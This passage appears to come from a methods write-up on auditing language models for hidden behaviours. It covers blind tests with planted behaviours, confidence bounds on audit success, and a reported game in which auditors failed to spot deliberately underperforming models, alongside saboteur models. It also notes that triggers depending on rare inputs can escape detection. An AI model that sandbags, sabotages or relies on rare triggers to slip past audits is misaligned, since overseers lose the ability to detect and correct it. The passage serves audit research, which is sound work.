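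To estimate $s$, the auditor can train known behaviours into copies of the base model and have someone who doesn't know the behaviours run the whole procedure on those copies. Even ten successes in ten trials would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 74%, because $0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$. The training data for the planted behaviours should include plenty of unrelated data, or the estimate will be too optimistic.

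The test should also include harmless models. Kocher and colleagues report a 2025 game in which auditors had to distinguish two models that deliberately underperformed from three normal ones, and classified only one of the five correctly. Anthropic tested a lighter version of its own pre-release audit on a similar mix of three saboteur models and two benign ones.

The audit report should state which checkpoints, layers and kinds of text the auditor compared, how much of the activations the dictionaries failed to reconstruct, and how many candidate latents the auditor had no time to test. A null result might read: "We found no new feature linked to deception at layers 12, 20 and 28 on chat and coding text. The same procedure found seven of ten planted behaviours, but neither of the two that depended on a rare trigger."
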